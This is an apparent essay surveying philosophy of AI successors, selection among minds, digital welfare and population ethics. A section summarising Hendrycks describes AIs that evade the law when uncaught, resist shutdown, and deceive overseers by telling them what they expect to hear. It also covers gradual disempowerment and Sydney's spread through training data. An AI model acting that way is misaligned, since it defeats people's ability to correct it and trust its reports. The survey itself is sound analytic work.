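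Carlsmith worries most about a true "locust", an agent that wants growth for its own sake. Suppose that burning a whole galaxy makes the next stage of expansion 1 per cent faster. An agent that wants paperclips would rather keep the galaxy, so it has a reason to agree with its rivals not to burn galaxies. A locust has no such reason, because it doesn't want the galaxy for anything else. Agreements can therefore prevent a race only when every competitor would be better off without it.

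How much this matters depends partly on warfare. The Eudaimonians can keep what they reach if defending a galaxy takes few resources. Otherwise, they may have to match the locusts' weapons indefinitely. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the expected loss from leaving locusts completely unchecked at about 20 per cent of the future's value, but thought serious precautions would be necessary if defence had too small an advantage. Nobody has evidence about space warfare that could settle the matter.

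### Would exact copying end selection?

Computers can check a copy against the original and correct errors, so uploads and artificial minds could reproduce almost without mutation. Engineers might encrypt a machine's controls so that any random change would destroy it. If values never changed from one generation to the next, selection might seem to have nothing to act on.

The growth calculation already assumes perfect copying, and the eudaemonic agents still lose. In the Price equation, exact copying removes the term for differences between parents and offspring but leaves the selection term. The selection term disappears only if every agent is alike or all types grow equally fast. Bostrom expects that some people alive today would gladly give up leisure to make many copies of themselves, and those copies would spread even without mutation. New types could also arise when minds learn, gain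 new abilities or combine modules in new ways. Preventing all of this might require a society that allowed no experiments and never changed.

If machines passed on their values exactly, selection could act on those values much more directly than it does on human values. Christiano points out that people pass on their values badly. Children form their own views, and a foundation gradually takes on the values of the people it can hire.

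Unreliable copying can help the eudaemonic agents or hurt them. Suppose that 0.5 per cent of the rivals' resources pass to eudaemonic agents each year, perhaps because some heirs rebel against their upbringing. Each group's share then settles at half, despite the gap in growth. If the flow is 1 per cent or more, the rivals' share never grows. But if 0.1 per cent of the eudaemonic agents' resources pass to others each year and nothing comes back, the eudaemonic agents lose half their share in about 690 years, even if both groups grow at the same rate.

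Carlsmith describes a pull towards valuing useful things for their own sake. An agent that gathers power in order to protect art may come to care about power itself, and that change could give it an advantage over agents that still spend resources on art. He leaves open whether any civilisation could foresee and prevent such changes over very long periods. He also doubts that we should want to prevent them completely, since that could rule out growth and learning too.

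### Selection among artificial minds

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI development already meets the conditions for natural selection. Companies adapt AIs to different jobs, so the AIs vary. Developers base new systems on old ones, so later AIs resemble earlier ones. Some AIs attract more users and imitators, so they spread faster. AI generations could eventually pass in minutes, so selection would have far more chances to act on AIs than on people.

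Hendrycks expects the result to be selfish AIs. Suppose one company instructs its AI never to break the law, and a competitor instructs its own only to avoid getting caught. The second AI has all the options of the first and a few more, so it will tend to earn more, and other companies will copy it. Likewise, an AI that is hard to switch off will outlast one that is easy to switch off.

The conditions show that selection can happen, but not which traits it will favour. Dogs meet them too, and they became friendlier to people because people chose which dogs to breed. If customers and courts could recognise and punish deceit, honest AIs might spread fastest. Hendrycks doubts that people will keep this power. Training rewards an AI for what people believe is right, and an AI that knows more than they do may earn more reward by telling them what they expect to hear. This is a good reason to doubt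 that human choices will always favour honesty, but the outcome still depends on how well people can check what AIs tell them.

Hendrycks also uses "selfish" broadly, to cover behaviour that helps an AI spread at the expense of people, such as taking over a person's job, whatever the AI intends. A world could therefore be full of selfish AIs without any of them being hostile. Hendrycks warns that competition could harm the AIs too, by trapping them in wasteful arms races and making them suffer, so people who welcome AIs as successors also have a reason to want limits on selection.

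*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without any AI seizing it. It argues that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well because they depended on people. For over a century, about 60 per cent of US output has gone to labour, and workers have spent their wages on things they wanted. If AIs do the work more cheaply, firms that keep people in charge will lose to firms that don't, and most people will lose the income that gave businesses a reason to serve them. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies will have less reason to listen to its citizens.

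The outcome could take either of the forms Bostrom distinguished. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay rich while AIs direct more and more of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, people can't meet their basic needs, perhaps because AIs have bid up the price of land and energy.

In their account of culture, Kulveit and colleagues describe a limit on harmful ideas that AI might remove. An idea can spread while harming the people who hold it, but until now an idea that destroyed its followers also destroyed its means of spreading. If AIs can create ideas and pass them on, an ideology could ruin people and keep spreading. Kulveit and colleagues give the small early example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts ended up in the training data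 of later models, and models from other companies could then adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because AIs could easily reproduce it.

People could lose their work to AIs without their values losing influence. Carlsmith gives the example of parents who hire a guard to protect their children. The guard does the work, but it serves the parents' values, and AIs could compete on people's behalf in the same way. This would require AIs that do what their owners want and laws that protect the owners' property. Even then, the growth gap could return among the owners, because someone who tells an AI to reinvest everything will build wealth faster than someone who has it pay for holidays and grandchildren.

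*Why do we need social singularity* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption. A war or a revolt against mass unemployment could interrupt it. But the pressure to replace people would return when progress resumed, so only a permanent halt would remove the problem.

### Changing which traits win

People could also change what selection rewards. Bostrom suggests taxing outsourcing and subsidising eudaemonic minds. He argues that laws and customs already help determine which types are fit, so this would not mean propping up the unfit. Suppose eudaemonic agents grow by 2 per cent a year and their rivals by 3 per cent. If the rivals had to give the eudaemonic agents 0.5 per cent of their resources each year, each side would end up with half of the total. The rivals could go on doing useful work, and Bostrom notes that harmless ones might make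 the eudaemonic agents richer than they would be alone.

Voluntary donations probably wouldn't be enough. A million people might want eudaemonic minds to exist in the distant future, but each person's contribution would make almost no difference, so each might spend the money on something else.

One country couldn't solve the problem alone either. Suppose a country with 99.9 per cent of the world's resources adopts this levy, and eudaemonic agents and their rivals each hold half of its wealth. The country then grows by 2.5 per cent a year, while competitors abroad that have no eudaemonic agents grow by 3 per cent. After about 1,380 years, the country holds only half of the world's resources. The levy slows the decline, but selection now acts between countries.

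Bostrom concludes that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, could control evolution. This could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance, a superintelligent machine or a moral code that people everywhere enforce. Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, similarly thinks that the behaviour of our descendants in space will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era.

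"Only" may be too strong. If defence is much easier than attack, a community could keep its territory and way of life while others grew faster elsewhere, though its share of the total would still shrink. Bostrom himself describes another route, in which agents form shifting alliances to fight over resources. If minds could bind themselves permanently to an alliance, some eudaemonic agents might join the winning side in return for lasting protection. He considers this a wasteful and dangerous way to reach what would in effect be a singleton.

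A singleton has its own dangers. Bostrom acknowledges that an oppressive regime could become global and permanent. Carlsmith compares a power that keeps new kinds of mind weak to Cronus, the Greek god who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. Even a singleton that isn't tyrannical might behave like a monopoly or a guild, keeping newcomers out and letting knowledge stagnate. Carlsmith still thinks the best futures would probably require substantial limits on competition, at least by agents that want only power and growth.

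Bostrom hopes that a singleton could leave most people alone, allow experiments and step in only when an experiment turned out to be dangerous. With uploads, it might have to step in very quickly. If one upload in a million began copying itself and its copies doubled every week, they would outnumber all the other uploads within five months, assuming the number of others stayed constant. To catch such an upload in time, the singleton would have to watch every upload closely.

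## What successors would need for the future to keep its value

Anyone who wanted to limit selection to protect what people value would have to decide which features of a mind to protect. Bostrom's eudaemonic agents are conscious and do some things for their own sake, but this description doesn't specify what those things should be. Philosophers' theories of what makes a life go well mostly agree about how to help a human being, but they disagree sharply about minds that someone could design from scratch.

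### Four theories of a good life

Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that its pleasant experiences outweigh its unpleasant ones. Desire theorists hold that it goes well to the extent that people get what they want. Objective-list theorists think certain things make a life better even for someone who doesn't want them, and their lists usually include knowledge, friendship and the appreciation of beauty. Perfectionists, whose view goes back to Aristotle, think creatures live well by developing the capacities central to their nature, such as reasoning in humans.

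In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill explain that hedonists, desire theorists and objective-list theorists rarely disagree in practice, because money, education and health usually help people enjoy themselves, get what they want and learn about the world. But a very advanced civilisation could build "happiness machines", which would feel constant bliss without any real autonomy or growth. A hedonist might want to fill the universe with them, while an objective-list theorist might think such a universe had lost almost everything of value.

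The choice of theory also affects how we judge three imagined successors. One is a society of uploaded humans who have kept their friendships, music and jokes. Another is a society of conscious minds so unlike ours that no human could understand their art. The third is an unconscious system that turns everything it can reach into a single product, which is paperclips in the standard example.

| Theory | Uploaded humans | Conscious but alien minds | Unconscious paperclip maker |
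|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Good if they feel, and mostly feel well | Good if they mostly feel well | Worthless |
| Desire satisfaction | Good if they get what they want | Good if they get what they want, however odd | Excellent if wanting needs no consciousness, otherwise worthless |
| Objective list | Good if they keep knowledge, friendship and beauty | Good if their bonds and arts count as friendship and beauty | Perhaps some knowledge, but little else |
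| Perfectionism | Good if they use their human capacities | Depends on whether the standard is human nature or their own | Worthless by the standard of human nature, but perhaps flourishing by its own |

The uploads look safest because they start with human capacities, but those capacities don't guarantee good lives. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes an imagined company that builds Emma, a computer emulation of a human brain, by averaging scans of thousands of volunteers. The averaging leaves her so impaired that she needs the equivalent of millions of years of processing before she can think coherently, and for part of that time she is in something like a dream or a psychosis. The company also confines her, watches her and alters her goals. A world full of Emmas could be bad by any of the four theories.

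To judge whether the alien minds live well, hedonists need to know only whether those minds enjoy their lives, and desire theorists only whether they get what they want. Objective-list theorists have to decide whether "friendship" covers a bond that no human has ever felt. Perfectionists have to decide whose nature sets the standard. If they choose human nature, the alien minds may do badly just for being different. If they choose each creature's own nature, a machine that makes paperclips superbly may be living very well.

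The paperclip maker is also a problem for the simplest desire theory, because it wants paperclips and gets them in enormous numbers. A desire theorist can reply that the paperclip maker doesn't really want anything, just as a thermostat doesn't want the room to be warm. The theorist can also count only the desires of conscious beings, but then has to explain why consciousness matters if a good life is simply one in which you get what you want.

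### Could artificial successors feel anything?

Under hedonism, value requires consciousness, because pleasure is an experience. An unconscious system would probably do badly on most objective lists too. It could store knowledge, but it is hard to see how it could appreciate a sunset or be fond of a friend. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, imagines a system that makes genuine discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them. He thinks a universe without anyone to witness it "might as well not be".

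Some people doubt that successors would need to be conscious to matter morally. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini argue that an artificial system could have wellbeing without being conscious. Carlsmith knows people who tie moral importance to consciousness much less closely than Yudkowsky does. They lean towards illusionism, roughly the view that consciousness as we usually imagine it is an illusion. Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026), in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, allow that consciousness may matter only because it tends to accompany other capacities that deserve moral consideration. If so, a successor with those capacities would still matter even if it weren't conscious.

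For everyone else, much depends on whether successors would be conscious, and even uploads might not be. The philosopher John Searle argued that simulating a brain on a computer doesn't produce a mind, just as simulating a hurricane doesn't make anything wet. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, reply that whether a simulation reproduces the real thing depends on what you simulate, since a simulated calculator really does add. An upload would have a real mind if consciousness is a matter of how a brain processes information, but if consciousness depends on living tissue, a society of uploads could go on writing love poems without anyone feeling love.

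Chandaria and colleagues sort theories of consciousness into five levels, according to whether consciousness depends on outward behaviour, computation, the physical pattern of cause and effect, a living body's efforts to maintain itself, or a body's interactions with its surroundings. For each level, they multiply the probability that it is the crucial one by the probability that a given system has what it requires. They then add the five results to get the probability that the system is conscious.

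Suppose an upload certainly meets the requirements for consciousness at the levels of behaviour and computation, and has a 5 per cent chance of meeting them at whichever other level might be crucial. Someone who is 80 per cent confident that behaviour or computation is crucial should give the upload an 81 per cent chance of being conscious. Someone who is only 20 per cent confident should give it a 24 per cent chance, even if the two agree on every fact about how the upload works.

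For current large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Chandaria and colleagues get answers from below 1 per cent to about 80 per cent. They warn that these figures show how much the assumptions matter and are not a measured range. Shiller and colleagues combined 13 perspectives on consciousness with information on 206 indicators, much of it from expert surveys. They found that the evidence was against consciousness in the language models of 2024, but not decisively, and was much weaker than the evidence against it in ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s.

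More capable models have appeared since then, and experts still disagree. Berg (2025), in *The Evidence for AI Consciousness, Today*, argues that we can no longer reasonably dismiss the possibility that the most advanced AIs are conscious. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, think that current artificial neural networks are probably not conscious, because of their architecture. The neuroscientist Steve Fleming, in *Unconscious by default?* (2026), doubts both the claim that AI is obviously not conscious and the claim that it probably already is.

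Chandaria and colleagues also point out that many signs of consciousness overlap with features needed for general intelligence. On some theories, more capable successors would therefore be more likely to be conscious, and Bostrom's mindless outsourcers would be less likely to win. On theories that require a living body, greater capability would not by itself make consciousness more likely.

### Individuals, art and curiosity

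In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), the blogger Scott Alexander describes two futures with artificial successors. In the optimistic one, AIs and cyborgs settle the galaxy while most humans stay behind or die out. The settlers argue about politics, build monuments to great robots of the past, and make art that we could understand no better than a caveman could understand James Joyce's *Ulysses*. In the pessimistic one, a paperclip maximiser kills everyone and leaves no record that humans existed. Alexander expects something in between, and lists the qualities that would make him more willing to accept it.

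Besides consciousness, he would want the successors to be distinct individuals. Millions of copies of a language model can run at once, but together they might be more like a hive mind than a nation. It isn't clear how to count them. Chandaria and colleagues report that the philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes several candidates for what counts as one individual, including the model itself, the hardware running it and the thread of a single conversation. Hoel and Aguirre argue that even if today's most advanced systems were conscious, their consciousness would be the wrong kind for personhood, and that their swarm-like nature makes this problem worse. A hedonist needn't object, since a hive mind's pleasure is still pleasure. But friendship requires at least two individuals, so a hive mind would lack something that most objective lists of goods include.

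Alexander also hopes that successors will have art, science, philosophy and curiosity. Some science would survive in almost any future, because even a paperclip maximiser needs physics. Art is less likely to survive if it comes mostly from a drive to show off, and he suspects that music is an accidental by-product of how human brains work. Training an AI ruthlessly for one goal might remove all of these.

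Successors with every quality on the list could still be unacceptable. If conscious, individual aliens with hopes and dreams were coming to kill humanity and take its resources, Alexander would want people to fight them off, because he thinks the basic rights to life, liberty and property matter more than how advanced the aliens are.

### How close must their values be to ours?

Yudkowsky doesn't expect anything like the optimistic story to happen by chance. He claims that any future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it have inherited human values reliably and in detail. He would welcome a galaxy of beings whose pleasures and projects we could never understand. But wanting a strange and wonderful universe is itself a human value, and he sees no reason why minds without that value would create one.

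He calls value fragile because losing one part of it can ruin the rest. His main example is boredom. A mind with every human value except a dislike of repetition might find the best possible experience and replay it forever. Intelligence alone wouldn't keep it seeking novelty, because exploring soon stops being useful. If it took a day to try each of a thousand activities, it would finish in under three years and could spend the next million years repeating the best one. In another example, a mind wants to feel that it has made a discovery or helped a friend, and doesn't care whether it really has.

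A hedonist might see nothing wrong with either future. In "An even deeper atheism", Carlsmith says some of his friends hold values of this kind. If Yudkowsky is right about what such values would do to the future, and the friends would still hold them after reflection, then the friends are in effect paperclip maximisers from Yudkowsky's point of view.

The closest thing to a formal argument for fragility that Carlsmith has seen is "extremal Goodhart", a variant of the economist Charles Goodhart's law that a measure becomes unreliable once people aim at it. Height is a good guide to age among children, but the tallest person in a city is probably not one of the oldest. Similarly, two sets of values may agree about familiar choices but disagree completely about which possible future is best. Carlsmith quotes Alexander's example of utilitarians and religious believers, who both approve of giving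 to charity. Taken to extremes, utilitarianism might lead to a universe full of rats on heroin, and religious morality to people singing God's praises for ever inside giant cubes of semiprecious stones.

This argument applies to any difference in values, including differences between humans. Classical utilitarians want to increase happiness and reduce suffering, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. The two groups may be very alike, but with unlimited power one would create endless bliss and the other might prefer an empty universe. Carlsmith extends the argument to the conclusion that people can't trust even their own future selves, whose values might shift slightly after reading a book or falling in love. Neither he nor Yudkowsky accepts this conclusion. But people who would trust other humans with the future, but not artificial minds, need a reason to think that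 human values are similar enough. They might say that humans would agree after enough reflection, which Carlsmith regards as a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended.

Small differences are not always ruinous. Suppose that true value and a slightly wrong measure of it together follow a bell-shaped distribution across possible futures, with a correlation of 0.9. Someone who chooses the future that scores highest on the wrong measure will get, on average, 90 per cent of the best available improvement over an average future. This holds whether they search a thousand futures or a trillion. Searching harder does the damage only if the correlation breaks down among unusual futures, as the correlation between height and age does once adults are included. Carlsmith thinks people who believe value is fragile need to say much more about when and why this would happen.

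He also suspects that much of the fear is really about power. People have never had identical values, and they can live together partly because no one has the power to rearrange the whole universe. But a world of competing paperclip makers and staple makers might be little better than a world of paperclips, so dividing power among many artificial minds would help only if some of them wanted something worthwhile.

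### Good successors that don't share our aims

In a 2018 post, "When is unaligned AI morally valuable?", Christiano asked whether the future could go well under AIs that people had failed to align. An aligned AI, in his sense, tries to do what people want. He calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 90 per cent chance of an aligned AI. If extinction is worth nothing, a good successor must be worth more than 90 per cent as much as an aligned AI.

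Christiano warns against confusing an AI that deserves kindness with an AI that wants good things. A conscious AI might deserve protection from suffering and still want to fill the galaxy with something worthless. People often think of AIs as their children, but he thinks comparing them to corporations is just as accurate, and imagines an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe in pursuit of profit.

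Christiano still thinks that some unaligned AIs would be good successors. Suppose that engineers simulated the Earth and let evolution run until it produced a civilisation. Its members would be aliens, but they would have evolved much as humans did, and Christiano doubts that small differences, such as slightly smaller planets, would matter much morally. He also finds the golden rule compelling, since we would want the aliens to give us a chance if our positions were reversed. He guessed that good successors could recover a quarter of the expected value lost by building unaligned AI, though he said that further thought might lower the figure to zero or raise it above 90 per cent. Even so, he would strongly prefer an aligned AI, because people could then take their time before making an irreversible choice.

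The simulated civilisation shows at most that good successors are possible, since companies don't build AIs this way. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* suggests that much of the pessimism about the AIs companies do build comes from stereotyping unaligned AIs as paperclip maximisers or as having more or less random preferences. Language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, so they are more closely connected to human culture than a mind with random preferences would be. But a model can learn to describe and imitate human values without being motivated by them.

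### Falling short of the best

Yudkowsky warns that the future may be worthless, while Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that even a very good future may fall far short of the best. They describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live happily and freely, science advances, and animals and digital beings hardly suffer. They argue that it could still be worth less than half as much as the best future humanity could feasibly achieve. By their definition, a coin toss between that best future and extinction would then be better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia.

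One of their reasons, apart from the size of the population, is that value may be a product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and variety. Suppose there are five factors, each scored from 0 to 1. If four are perfect and one is 0.1, the average is 0.82 but the product is only 0.1. Even five scores of 0.9 multiply to 0.59. If the factors are independent and each is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, the expected value is about 0.03.

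This result depends on multiplying the factors. Multiplication is plausible for consciousness, because freedom and variety may be worth nothing to beings that feel nothing. It is less plausible for variety, because a world of happy, free clones would lack some value, but far from all of it.

Many people would also refuse the coin toss, and Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their view isn't intuitively obvious. They reply that when they try to spell out a moral view on which near-best futures are easy to reach, it usually turns out to be either demanding after all or implausible. But Moorhouse says in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* (2026) that it would be a mistake to think of a future worth a tiny fraction of the best one as barren or hollow.

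### Would capable minds agree about what is good?

Successors might not need to inherit our values if capable minds tend to reach the same values on their own. If moral realists are right that some moral truths don't depend on anyone's attitudes, an artificial mind might discover them the way it might discover new mathematics. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* reports the philosopher Michael Smith's argument that moral debate has tended to produce agreement and that this is evidence for realism.

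What Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, counts against this hope. Yudkowsky supports it by arguing, in a passage Carlsmith quotes, that reality corrects false beliefs but not goals. An engineer who is wrong about the strength of steel will see bridges fall down, but a mind that wants paperclips and gets them has made no mistake that the world could reveal.

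Moral realism and the orthogonality thesis could both be true, because a mind might know that paperclips are worthless and make them anyway. Externalists think that a moral belief can leave someone unmoved. Internalists think that anyone who sincerely believes an act is wrong will be at least somewhat less inclined to do it. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that neither view guarantees good behaviour. If externalists are right, people could learn the moral truth and ignore it, and if internalists are right, people could avoid learning it, the way they avoid lectures about how much they ought to give to charity.

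Moorhouse and MacAskill expect even less agreement if there are no independent moral truths. Two people who both became classical utilitarians would still have to agree on which experiences are best and which kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. Present agreement doesn't show that they would, just as people who leave the same spot will still be close together after ten metres but may be far apart after a hundred miles. Some agreement also comes from pressure. The Mormon Church, for example, gave up polygamy in 1890 after pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

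If realism is false, successors unlike us could still be good by the value-relative standard. People can be glad that others enjoy their lives without sharing their tastes, so a society whose art we couldn't understand could be good by our standard even if its members never came to agree with us. The paperclip maker could not be good by that standard unless we came to value paperclips or the satisfaction of desires that no one feels.

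MacAskill estimates that the future, if humanity survives, will have 5 to 10 per cent of the value it could have. He once put the figure below 1 per cent, and raised it partly because people with different values could trade. One group might turn the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia while another used the remaining galaxies for something else, and both could get nearly everything they wanted. Moorhouse and MacAskill think trade could work under the right conditions even if only a small minority had the right values, and they consider minorities as small as one in a million. But the minority would need resources to trade with, and would have none if humans handed everything over to successors that wanted only paperclips.

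## How theories of population ethics count replacement

Even if we knew how well each successor's life would go, we would still have to compare futures with different numbers of individuals, most of whom would exist in only one of those futures. Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy that deals with such comparisons.

### Three futures

Suppose ten billion people are alive and the future can go in three ways. Welfare measures how well a life goes for whoever lives it. A life with welfare above zero is worth living, and one with welfare below zero is worse than no life at all.

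- In A, the ten billion people have welfare of 50 each, and a trillion more people follow them, also at 50.
- In B, the ten billion have 30 each and no human descendants. They are followed by 100 trillion artificial minds at 5 each.
- In C, the ten billion have 30 each and nobody follows them.

The total view ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's welfare, and the average view ranks them by that sum divided by the number of individuals. A critical-level view subtracts a fixed amount, 10 in this example, from each life's welfare before adding, so a new life improves the world only if its welfare is above that amount. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. In the simplest version, only people who already exist count.

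| View | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 50.5 trillion | 500.3 trillion | 0.3 trillion | B, A, C |
| Average | 50 | 5 | 30 | A, C, B |
| Critical level of 10 | 40.4 trillion | −499.8 trillion | 0.2 trillion | A, C, B |
| Existing people only | 0.5 trillion | 0.3 trillion | 0.3 trillion | A, then B and C level |

Only the total view ranks replacement first. It does so because there are so many artificial lives, although each is much worse than a human life in A. A critical level of about 4.5 is enough to rank A above B. If the critical level is above 5, each artificial life makes the world worse, so even extinction without successors ranks above B.

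The total view favours B only if the artificial minds have welfare, which they may not if they aren't conscious. If p is the probability that they have welfare, B's expected total is 0.3 + 500p trillion, which exceeds A's 50.5 trillion only if p is above about 10 per cent. If the minds might also suffer, with welfare of −5, B has the higher expected total only if the probability that their lives are good exceeds the probability that they are bad by more than about ten percentage points.

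These thresholds fall as the number of artificial minds grows. With a thousand times as many, a 0.01 per cent chance that they had welfare would be roughly enough to make B better than A. In Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), William MacAskill sees much in favour of the total view but counts this "fanaticism" about small chances of enormous gains among its most serious problems.

The average and critical-level views also have an awkward result, which philosophers call the Sadistic Conclusion. Suppose that the ten billion people at 30 will be succeeded by either the 100 trillion minds at 5 or a billion minds in torment at −50. The average would be about 5 with the mildly happy minds and about 23 with the tormented ones, so torment ranks higher on the average view. It also ranks higher with a critical level of 10, because 100 trillion deductions of 5 add up to far more than a billion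 deductions of 60.

### People who exist only if we create them

The philosopher Jan Narveson summed up the person-affecting idea in the slogan that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people" (quoted in Shulman and Bostrom, 2020, *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*). On this view, the fact that the trillion people from A never exist in C makes nobody worse off.

The simplest version, which counts only existing people, goes too far. It implies that B and C are still equally good if the 100 trillion artificial minds are in agony, and that B is better if their agony slightly benefits people alive today. Shulman and Bostrom point out that it would also give us no moral reason to limit the effects of climate change on future generations.

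Many philosophers therefore accept the procreation asymmetry, which holds that we have reason not to create a life if it would be miserable, but no reason to create one just because it would be happy. On this view, B and C are still equally good if the artificial minds have welfare of 5, but B is far worse than C if they have −5.

The asymmetry can make extinction look attractive. Suppose that one in a hundred of the trillion people who follow in A has a miserable life at −50, so that these ten billion lives take 0.5 trillion off A's score. If the happy lives count for nothing, A scores zero and C, at 0.3 trillion, is better. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, draws on his argument that the asymmetry does not support anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong to have children. One way to avoid that result is to let happy lives offset miserable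 ones but otherwise add nothing. The 990 billion happy people in A would then easily offset the ten billion miserable ones, and A would rank first again.

### The Repugnant Conclusion

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit showed that under the total view, enough lives barely worth living would outweigh any population of very good lives. He called this the Repugnant Conclusion. For example, if the artificial minds in B had a welfare of only 0.1, so that their lives were barely worth living, B would still rank above A as long as it had more than 502 trillion of them. MacAskill also describes a "Very Repugnant Conclusion", in which the larger population includes vast numbers of people in agony but still ranks higher because it has enough barely good lives.

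A similar conclusion is hard to avoid even without assuming the total view. Suppose we start with A and add 100 trillion artificial minds at welfare 5, without affecting anyone else. Nobody is worse off and the newcomers have lives worth living, so the world doesn't seem to have become worse. If everyone's welfare then changes to 6, the humans lose a great deal, but total welfare, average welfare and equality all rise, which looks like an improvement. If we accept both judgements, 101 trillion lives at 6 are better than A. Parfit called this the Mere Addition Paradox.

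The first judgement is false on the average view and on a critical-level view with the level set at 10, because the new lives at 5 lower the score. But both views imply the Sadistic Conclusion. A person-affecting theorist can reject the second judgement, because each human loses 44 units. Defenders of the total view often accept the Repugnant Conclusion and reply that nobody can picture trillions of lives, so we shouldn't put much trust in our intuitions about them.

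### Minds that get more from the same resources

The artificial lives in B are worse than human lives, but Shulman and Bostrom argue that artificial lives could be much better than ours and need far fewer resources. They call a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into wellbeing a "super-beneficiary". The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined such a creature in 1974, which he called a utility monster. He used it to object to utilitarianism, which would apparently require us to sacrifice everyone else to it.

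Shulman and Bostrom list nine ways to produce super-beneficiaries, some of which require only ordinary good experiences. Software is easy to copy, and a digital mind might need very little energy. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. Faster hardware could also give a mind thousands of years of experience in one calendar year.

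Engineers might also make the experiences better. An animal that stays in a fire for a few moments can lose all its future offspring, but no single meal adds nearly as many. Selection may therefore have made our worst pains more intense than our best pleasures, and designed minds needn't have that imbalance. If welfare consists in getting what one wants, it could be even easier to provide. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of a mind that wants there to be at least fourteen stars.

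*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that the list confuses two possibilities. One digital mind might gain more from a resource than any human could, or a huge number of digital minds might together gain more although none of them is unusual. The difference matters to person-affecting theorists because speeding up a mind can benefit someone who already exists, while copying it may only create someone new.

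A person-affecting theorist can see no reason to create super-beneficiaries, but once they exist, their interests count. A simple utilitarian would then give them everything, even if humanity perished. More widely shared principles could also endanger humans. If a government paid every mind the same basic income and digital minds multiplied quickly, the payment could fall below what a human needs to survive.

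Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99 per cent of all resources and humans get 0.01 per cent. On the total view, this is about 99.99 per cent as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. They think it might also be more than 90 per cent as good for humans as keeping everything, because digital minds could make the world astronomically rich. So even on the total view, getting rid of the last humans would add almost nothing. Enforcing this bargain would be harder once digital minds vastly outnumbered humans and thought much faster.

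### Shiller's case for stepping aside

In *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), the philosopher Derek Shiller argues that humanity should arrange its own extinction so that better-off artificial beings can have its resources. His argument has four premises:

1. We will be able to create artificial minds that resemble ours in every morally relevant way we wish.
2. It will be comparatively easy to create them without human failings such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nobody could fulfil.
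3. We should make future generations much better off whenever this would cost us comparatively little, even if it changes who will exist.
4. The resources that sustain human lives could sustain artificial lives that are much better.

Shiller assumes the first two premises and mostly defends the third, which he calls the Future Beneficence Principle. He starts from a more widely accepted principle, that we shouldn't benefit ourselves if future generations would lose far more than we gain. For example, it seems wrong to keep heating the planet for profit, even if our choice affects which people are born. If we accept this principle, he argues, we should also accept a duty to make the future better.

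Shiller argues against treating harm to future people as worse than a failure to help them. A choice that changes who will exist usually doesn't lower any particular future person's welfare, because it produces one group of people instead of another. He concludes that a duty not to lower future welfare must really be a duty not to choose the worse-off group, which is the same as a duty to choose the better-off one. He adds that most large policies both help and harm the future, so if only the harms counted, we could hardly do anything.

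This argument doesn't depend on the total view. Suppose that in a fourth future, D, the ten billion people have a welfare of 45 each, and a trillion artificial minds with a welfare of 80 each follow them. D has as many lives as A, but most of them are better.

| View | A | D |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 50.5 trillion | 80.5 trillion |
| Average | 50 | about 80 |
| Critical level of 10 | 40.4 trillion | 70.4 trillion |
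| Existing people only | 0.5 trillion | 0.45 trillion |

Someone who rejects B as repugnant therefore still has to explain what is wrong with D. A person-affecting theorist can object that each existing person loses five units in D, but this objection no longer applies if artificial minds make up for the loss, perhaps by providing better medicine.

Shiller wants replacement to happen without anyone being killed or forced to give up having children. Each generation could be smaller than the last, and the final humans would have their "artificial progeny" for company. He claims that this would be the good and decent thing to do, but leaves open whether we would be obliged to do it, since people may have a right to natural children.

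One objection Shiller considers is that struggle and imperfection give human lives depth. He answers that designers could give artificial minds whatever imperfections made their lives better, and that humans are very unlikely to have the ideal amount of misery already. Another objection is that we could improve humans instead. Shiller thinks it would be easier to start afresh than to repair bodies that weren't designed to be easy to fix, and that even perfected humans would need a lot of food and space.

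The last objection is that humans add to the world's diversity. Shiller replies that artificial minds could differ from one another far more than people do. But he also says that a token number of humans could remain in small communities without violating the spirit of his proposal. This considerably weakens the case for extinction. It suggests that what matters is how most resources are used, so Shulman and Bostrom's compromise would do almost as well as extinction.

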